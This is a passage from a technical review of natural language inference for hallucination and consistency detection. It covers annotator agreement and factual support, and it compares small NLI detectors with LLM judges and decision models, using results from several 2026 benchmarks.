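Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, gives better evidence that neutral is difficult. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) describes AmbiEnt, an NLI dataset designed to include ambiguous sentences. Four people labelled the same 50 examples, and kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. Neutral also had the lowest agreement in SNLI.

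The AmbiEnt researchers found that individual annotators could recognise ambiguity and that it explained much of the variation in labels. Two people who choose different labels may therefore have understood the sentence differently, without either being careless.

### Entailment and factual support

Another objection is that entailment is the wrong relation to test. Mor-Lan and Levi (2024) argue in *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI* that sentences in news articles often make each other more or less plausible without entailing or contradicting each other. Under their definition, a premise factually supports a hypothesis if learning that the premise is true makes the hypothesis more likely, and undermines the hypothesis if learning this makes it less likely.

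In one of their examples, the premise quotes someone saying that a nightclub can't operate with social distancing, and the hypothesis is that a large bar company plans to reopen without COVID measures. The premise makes that plan more plausible but doesn't establish it, so the pair is labelled supporting in their scheme but would be neutral in NLI. In another pair, the premise is a photo caption describing people queuing outside a luxury shop in 2021, and the hypothesis is that luxury sales plunged in 2020. They label this pair undermining, although both statements could easily be true together.

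Mor-Lan and Levi applied both schemes to pairs of sentences from the same news articles and to 500 pairs from MNLI. (The paper gives the number of news pairs as 1,507, but the counts in its comparison add up to 1,603.)

| Factual relation | News, entailment | News, neutral | News, contradiction | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, neutral | MNLI, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 48 | 245 | 0 | 155 | 67 | 5 |
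| Undermining | 0 | 113 | 67 | 1 | 2 | 174 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,130 | 0 | 10 | 69 | 17 |

In the news articles, 84% of supporting pairs were not entailments and 63% of undermining pairs were not contradictions, compared with 32% and 2% in MNLI. Nearly half of MNLI's neutral pairs are supporting and almost none are undermining, as its instructions to workers would suggest. Its training data therefore cont”ains few neutral pairs in which the premise makes the hypothesis less likely, and a model trained on it may misclassify such claims as contradictions.

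An NLI model reached 72% accuracy on the news pairs without further training, with its labels converted directly to the new ones. About 70% of all the news pairs were neither supporting nor undermining, so always giving that answer would be almost as accurate.

These results show that NLI labels miss many relations between statements in the news, but they don't show that a consistency detector should use factual support instead. The paired sentences came from the same article, and neither summarized the other. A summary of the nightclub quotation that mentioned the bar company's plans would still add information, however plausible.

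Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, cite the distinction but still count a claim in a health summary as supported only if an NLI model labels it entailed. That seems right for their purpose. In their simulated records, poor sleep tends to raise resting heart rate, but a summary shouldn't report a raised heart rate just because the person slept badly. Factual support is more useful for deciding which neutral claims a human reviewer should check first.

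### Whether clearer instructions would help

Vague instructions may be the main reason people disagree, and some evidence supports this. Mor-Lan and Levi's two annotators, one of whom was an author, agreed on 95.2% of the shared pairs under both schemes, with a kappa of 0.85 for NLI labels. In the datasets that Tang, Goyal and colleagues collected, kappa was 0.80 for XSumFaith's trained annotators and 0.53 for FRANK's crowdworkers.

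However, experts don't always agree. Two experts who annotated another of those datasets, CLIFF, reached a kappa of only 0.35 on XSum summaries and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail summaries. Their task was harder in one respect, because they had to label individual words and distinguish outside knowledge from other additions.

AmbiFC provides a more direct test. Its workers had to pass a quiz, and the researchers reviewed their first 100 answers. In a check of more than 12,000 tasks, only about 3% of answers broke the guidelines, yet kappa for the whole dataset was 0.36. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who were following the instructions. But the instructions left the standard of proof to the workers, who had to mark any sentence "sufficient to persuade them" that a claim was true or false. A stricter standard might have improved agreement.

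Of the ambiguous cases that Seo and colleagues found, 30% are numerical or knowledge cases, and a rule about rounding and another about background knowledge might settle most of them. Rules would probably help less with the two-thirds that are contextual or linguistic, because the source is incomplete or the wording has several meanings. HoVer's annotators often disagreed despite having a long list of rules.

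Rules can also help annotators agree within a dataset while increasing disagreement between datasets, as the FEVER and FEVEROUS rules did for the claim that Shakira is Canadian. None of these studies gave comparable groups of annotators the same examples with different instructions, which would be the best way to measure how much disagreement clearer rules remove.

Until someone runs that experiment, a team can keep every annotator's label and report results separately for agreed and disputed examples. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends training on the full spread of labels when people have good reasons to disagree. If three of five annotators choose neutral and two choose entailment, the training target becomes 60% neutral and 40% entailment. Across three image and text datasets, this reduced a standard measure of the difference between the models' probabilities and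 the annotators' labels by 32% on average, without lowering accuracy.

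## Comparing inference-based detectors with LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a claim. It can read a long source at once and follow written rules, but it costs far more to run than a small NLI model. It is still unclear how much accuracy a judge adds for the extra cost. The 2026 benchmarks that include NLI detectors either leave out strong judges or use the NLI model in a way that limits its performance, and the most useful 2026 study of judges does not include an NLI detector.

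In the closest direct comparison, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about five points higher than MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model on fact-checking examples that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. However, the cleaning probably favoured general language models.

### Small detectors on LLM-AggreFact

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues published LLM-AggreFact results for ten detectors, none of them an LLM judge. The table gives each detector's average F1 over the benchmark's eleven datasets, with Lin and colleagues' own models in the first two rows.

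| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase consistency, DeBERTa | 79.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency, Flan-T5 | 79.1% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 78.5% |
| FactCC | 77.3% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 77.1% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 76.5% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 76.4% |
| AlignScore | 74.2% |
| SummaC, basic | 67.3% |
| SummaC, learned | 64.7% |

An LLM judge would compare much more favorably with SummaC than with FactCG, so the choice of detector matters. SummaC applies an ordinary NLI model to pairs of sentences, while the top-performing detectors, including FactCG, were also trained on examples made for checking claims.

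F1 is also a poor yardstick for judges, since it can reward a detector that gives almost every claim the same label.

### Detection on a laptop

Faujdar and Kadvani tested detectors that need no GPU, also in June 2026. They used HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible but false answers, dialogue replies and summaries. The NLI model was a DeBERTa with 184 million parameters, trained on MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. It took the whole response as the hypothesis and 800 characters of the source, plus a little context, as the premise. The score was 1 minus the entailment probability. The table gives AUC.

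| Method | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 81.7% | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| Sentence similarity | 73.6% | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| NLI | 79.5% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| NLI and similarity combined | 87.3% | 74.9% | 57.4% |

Part of the combined method's lead may come from how ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval. Faujdar and Kadvani counted similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination, because the dataset's false responses tend to resemble the source more than its true ones do. Many true answers are just a name or a number, which also gave the NLI model too little text to confirm. On data where consistent texts stay close to the source, the similarity score might wrongly flag them as hallucinated.

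The near-chance result on summaries comes largely from cutting off the source. The median article had 3,458 characters, so limiting the premise to 800 removed about three-quarters of it. Doubling the premise to 1,600 characters raised the AUC to 62.9%, but at 3,200 characters it fell to 57.7%, probably because many premises then exceeded the 512 tokens the model is configured for. Comparing each summary sentence with every 800-character chunk of the article, as SummaC would, and averaging the best scores gave an AUC of 68.3% with the same model.

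That method needs about 20 times as many NLI calls. The laptop handled 3.9 responses a second in the original set-up, so at the same speed per call, it would take about five seconds to check one summary. Hosted LLM judges can respond in two seconds, so a small model is not always faster for long sources, at least without a GPU.

### A weak judge and missing evidence

*HalluScan*, from May 2026, tests both an NLI detector and an LLM judge on 600 answers by four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The NLI detector, a large DeBERTa trained on MNLI, compares each claim in an answer with the best-matching evidence passage. The answer's score is 1 minus the average entailment probability. The AUC was 58.4% for the NLI detector and 51.0% for the judge. Asking the answering model to rate its own claims did better than either, at 68.8%.

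The judge's figure was slightly below 50% until the researcher reversed its scores. The paper doesn't name the judge, but every language model in the study ran on one 16 GB graphics card without paid services, so the judge was presumably small. Its failure is weak evidence about current frontier models.

The NLI result isn't a fair test of consistency detection either. The questions came from general-knowledge and science datasets, and the labels recorded whether an answer matched the reference answers, not whether a supplied source supported it. The NLI scores clustered near 1, which means the model found almost no claims entailed. A more likely explanation than the paper's is that the evidence seldom stated the answer, so both true and false answers were neutral. The paper attributes the clustering to NLI models' tendency to give fluent text high entailment scores, but that would have pushed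 the scores towards zero.

### An NLI model that never sees the source

*OpenHalDet*, the June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets. Its NLI detector is the version of SelfCheckGPT described earlier, which uses a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI to find contradictions between sampled answers, without using the source. Its closest method to an LLM judge is self-evaluation, in which the answering model is given the task and its own answer to grade. The table compares the two methods' AUCs.

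| Answering model | RAGTruth, NLI | RAGTruth, self-evaluation | All datasets, NLI | All datasets, self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 73.0% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.6% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.9% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.0% | 54.0% | 62.2% | 70.6% |

With the Qwen models, self-evaluation is eight or nine points better overall but more than ten points worse on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to consistency detection. These models seem poor at checking their own answers against a source, though a separate judge might do better.

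The lower AUCs may be inflated. None in the main results is below 50%, although dozens are between 50% and 52%. Weak detectors should sometimes fall below 50% by chance, so Li and colleagues may have reversed a detector's scores wherever it ranked answers the wrong way round.

The detector was also slower than self-evaluation, taking 441 seconds per 100 examples on a data-centre GPU, against 174. Final scoring, including the NLI model, took only about five of the 441 seconds. Generating the extra answers took most of the rest, and an NLI detector that takes the source as input doesn't need them.

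### Decision models and a generative judge

Decision models are a new kind of judge. They follow criteria written in a prompt, as LLM judges do, but they return a probability for each allowed label, as NLI models do, instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared five of them with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

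The most relevant of its five tasks uses 2,675 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 contain something that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The costs below are scaled up from the study's totals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost per million responses | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (Perplexity) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $34 | 0.34 s |
| gpt-6-sol (OpenAI) | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4,100 | 2.0 s |
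| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $83 | 0.28 s |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $67 | 0.32 s |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $408 | 0.62 s |
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $164 | 0.26 s |

The top two models have the same balanced accuracy, but gpt-6-sol would leave many more flagged responses to check than pplx. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses contain an error. At these rates, gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of them and raise about 274 false alarms, while pplx would catch 34 and raise about 30. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

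The errors that pplx misses tend to be isolated or subtle. It flagged 96% of responses with three or more marked errors but 57% of those with one. gpt-6-sol flagged 91% of the responses with one error. When annotators had marked only subtle errors, pplx flagged 42% of responses. A team that can't tolerate any false claims would have good reason to pay for the larger model.

These figures can't be compared with NLI results on RAGTruth, because OpenHalDet uses new responses with labels from GPT-4o-mini, and Lin and colleagues report F1 on individual claims. Running FactCG on the same 2,675 responses would allow a comparison and take little compute.

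### Whether judges escape the no-evidence problem

An LLM judge's prompt can define the labels directly, so the judge doesn't have to use the conflicting labels of merged training datasets. But the prompt must also specify what the judge should compare a claim with. Liu and colleagues used three prompts that are relevant to this requirement.

A claim is a factual contradiction only if reliable information about the world shows that it is false, so a "merely unsupported" claim doesn't count. Factual fabrication covers invented details, claims that no available source can substantiate, and opinions or exaggerations presented as fact. The prompts for these two categories test claims against world knowledge. Only the prompt for context inconsistency supplies a source, and it gives contradicted and unsupported claims the same label.

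The table applies the three definitions to invented claims, with a source that wrongly states that Google was founded in 2001.

| Claim | Relation to the source | Context inconsistency | Factual contradiction | Factual fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google was founded in 2001. | Entailment | No | Yes | No |
| Google was founded in 1998. | Contradiction | Yes | No | No |
| Google's head office is in California. | Neutral | Yes | No | No |
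| Google's first employee disliked tea. | Neutral | Yes | No | Yes |

A no-evidence label has to distinguish the claim about 1998 from the one about California. All three prompts treat the two claims alike, so combining the prompts wouldn't produce the label.

The results also can't show whether the judges distinguished contradiction from fabrication. gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 81.6% on contradictions and 82.1% on fabrications. But Liu and colleagues left responses that contained only a fabrication out of the contradiction test, and responses that contained only a contradiction out of the fabrication test. A judge that answered yes to any factual error, whatever its type, could have scored just as well.

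HADTest, one of the two sources for these tests, contains 120 responses with a contradiction and 141 with a fabrication. Running each prompt on the other group would take 261 more calls per model and show how often the judge mistakes one type of error for the other. However, the judge would still be checking responses against facts about the world rather than against a source text.

When Qiu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with three labels, it overused "not enough information" and labeled too few claims as refuted. This is the nearest evidence on source-based confusion, and larger models may behave differently.

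A three-way prompt might also change whether a judge accepts or rejects a claim. A judge that can choose the milder label "not enough information" might reject borderline claims that it would accept if the only other choice were "inconsistent". Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each task, so their results don't show how much the wording matters.

RAGTruth would suit a direct test because its annotations distinguish conflicts from baseless information. Researchers could give the same judge a two-way and a three-way prompt for each marked claim and for a sample of supported ones. They could then merge the two negative answers from the three-way prompt to see whether that prompt changed how often the judge accepted claims. The unmerged answers would give a confusion matrix. Researchers could also test an NLI model trained on three labels to see whether the judge is any better than that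 model at telling conflicts from baseless information.

### Sending uncertain cases to another model

In a cascade, one model decides most cases and passes low-confidence cases to one or more others. Liu and colleagues built cascades entirely from decision models. On the RAGTruth task, the best one started with pplx and used only one other model. Its balanced accuracy was 84.6%, which is 2.0 points higher than pplx alone and 1.9 points higher than gpt-6-sol, and it cost at most 3.3% as much as gpt-6-sol.

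Liu and colleagues chose what share of responses the first model would pass on by using the same responses they tested, which inflates the result. When they chose it on separate responses, the cascades lost at most about half a point. Accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of responses and fell when it passed on more. Giving three models equal votes did worse than using pplx alone on this task, since two weaker models could outvote it.

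Liu and colleagues didn't test a cascade that ended with gpt-6-sol, but the two models' mistakes suggest that one could work. The models were wrong on the same response in only 4% of the RAGTruth cases, and their error rates imply that they disagreed on about 26%. If people settled the disagreements, they would review about a quarter of the responses. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which a cascade from jev to a generative judge matched the judge at lower cost.

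Passing uncertain cases to a second stage works only if the first stage's confidence reflects its accuracy. Across the five tasks, gpt-6-sol assigned at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions and to 69% of its mistakes, so it would make a poor first stage. pplx and three of the other decision models assigned that much confidence to only 10% to 30% of their mistakes.

The evidence for routing answers between NLI and language models is thinner. *HalluScan* proposes sending 40% of answers to its NLI detector and the rest to methods that need several runs of a language model, and it estimates the system's AUC at 63.4%. This estimate is the average of the separate methods' AUCs, weighted by the share of answers each would receive. The real AUC could be higher or lower, depending on how well the system picks the easy answers.

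An NLI detector could still be a sensible first stage for consistency checking. It could accept claims with very high entailment scores and send the rest to an LLM judge, with the cut-off set on labelled examples so that few inconsistent claims pass. A cut-off on confidence alone would be riskier, because NLI models are often confident when they mistake unrelated text for a contradiction.

### When each option makes sense

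A small detector is the natural choice when a team has many short texts to check or can't send its documents to an outside company. Faujdar and Kadvani scored 2,000 responses on a laptop in about nine minutes with the simplest set-up. Some decision models also have open weights, but the two in the study with published sizes have 27 billion parameters each, almost 150 times as many as the DeBERTa model run on the laptop.

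A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Liu and colleagues logged only a general name, without a version, for four of the six models they used, including gpt-6-sol. Anyone who repeats the study may therefore be testing a different model, and a team that relies on a hosted model should recheck its cut-offs regularly.

Judges are better suited to sources that a small model can process only in pieces. They also seem promising for claims that need several steps of support, where even FactCG often failed to detect that a necessary sentence was missing. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since none of these studies ran the same deletion test on a current judge. But the larger model led pplx most clearly in finding violated instructions (78.9% against 71.1%) and internal contradictions (77.1% against 73.3%), which both require comparing several parts of a text.

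A judge is also easier to adapt when requirements change. The context-inconsistency prompt includes instructions to ignore harmless introductory wording and accept reasonable inferences. A team could add a sentence exempting personal remarks, such as the speaker's love of pancakes in the earlier dialogue, and test the new rule the same day. To make the same change, an NLI model would need a different scoring rule or new training data.
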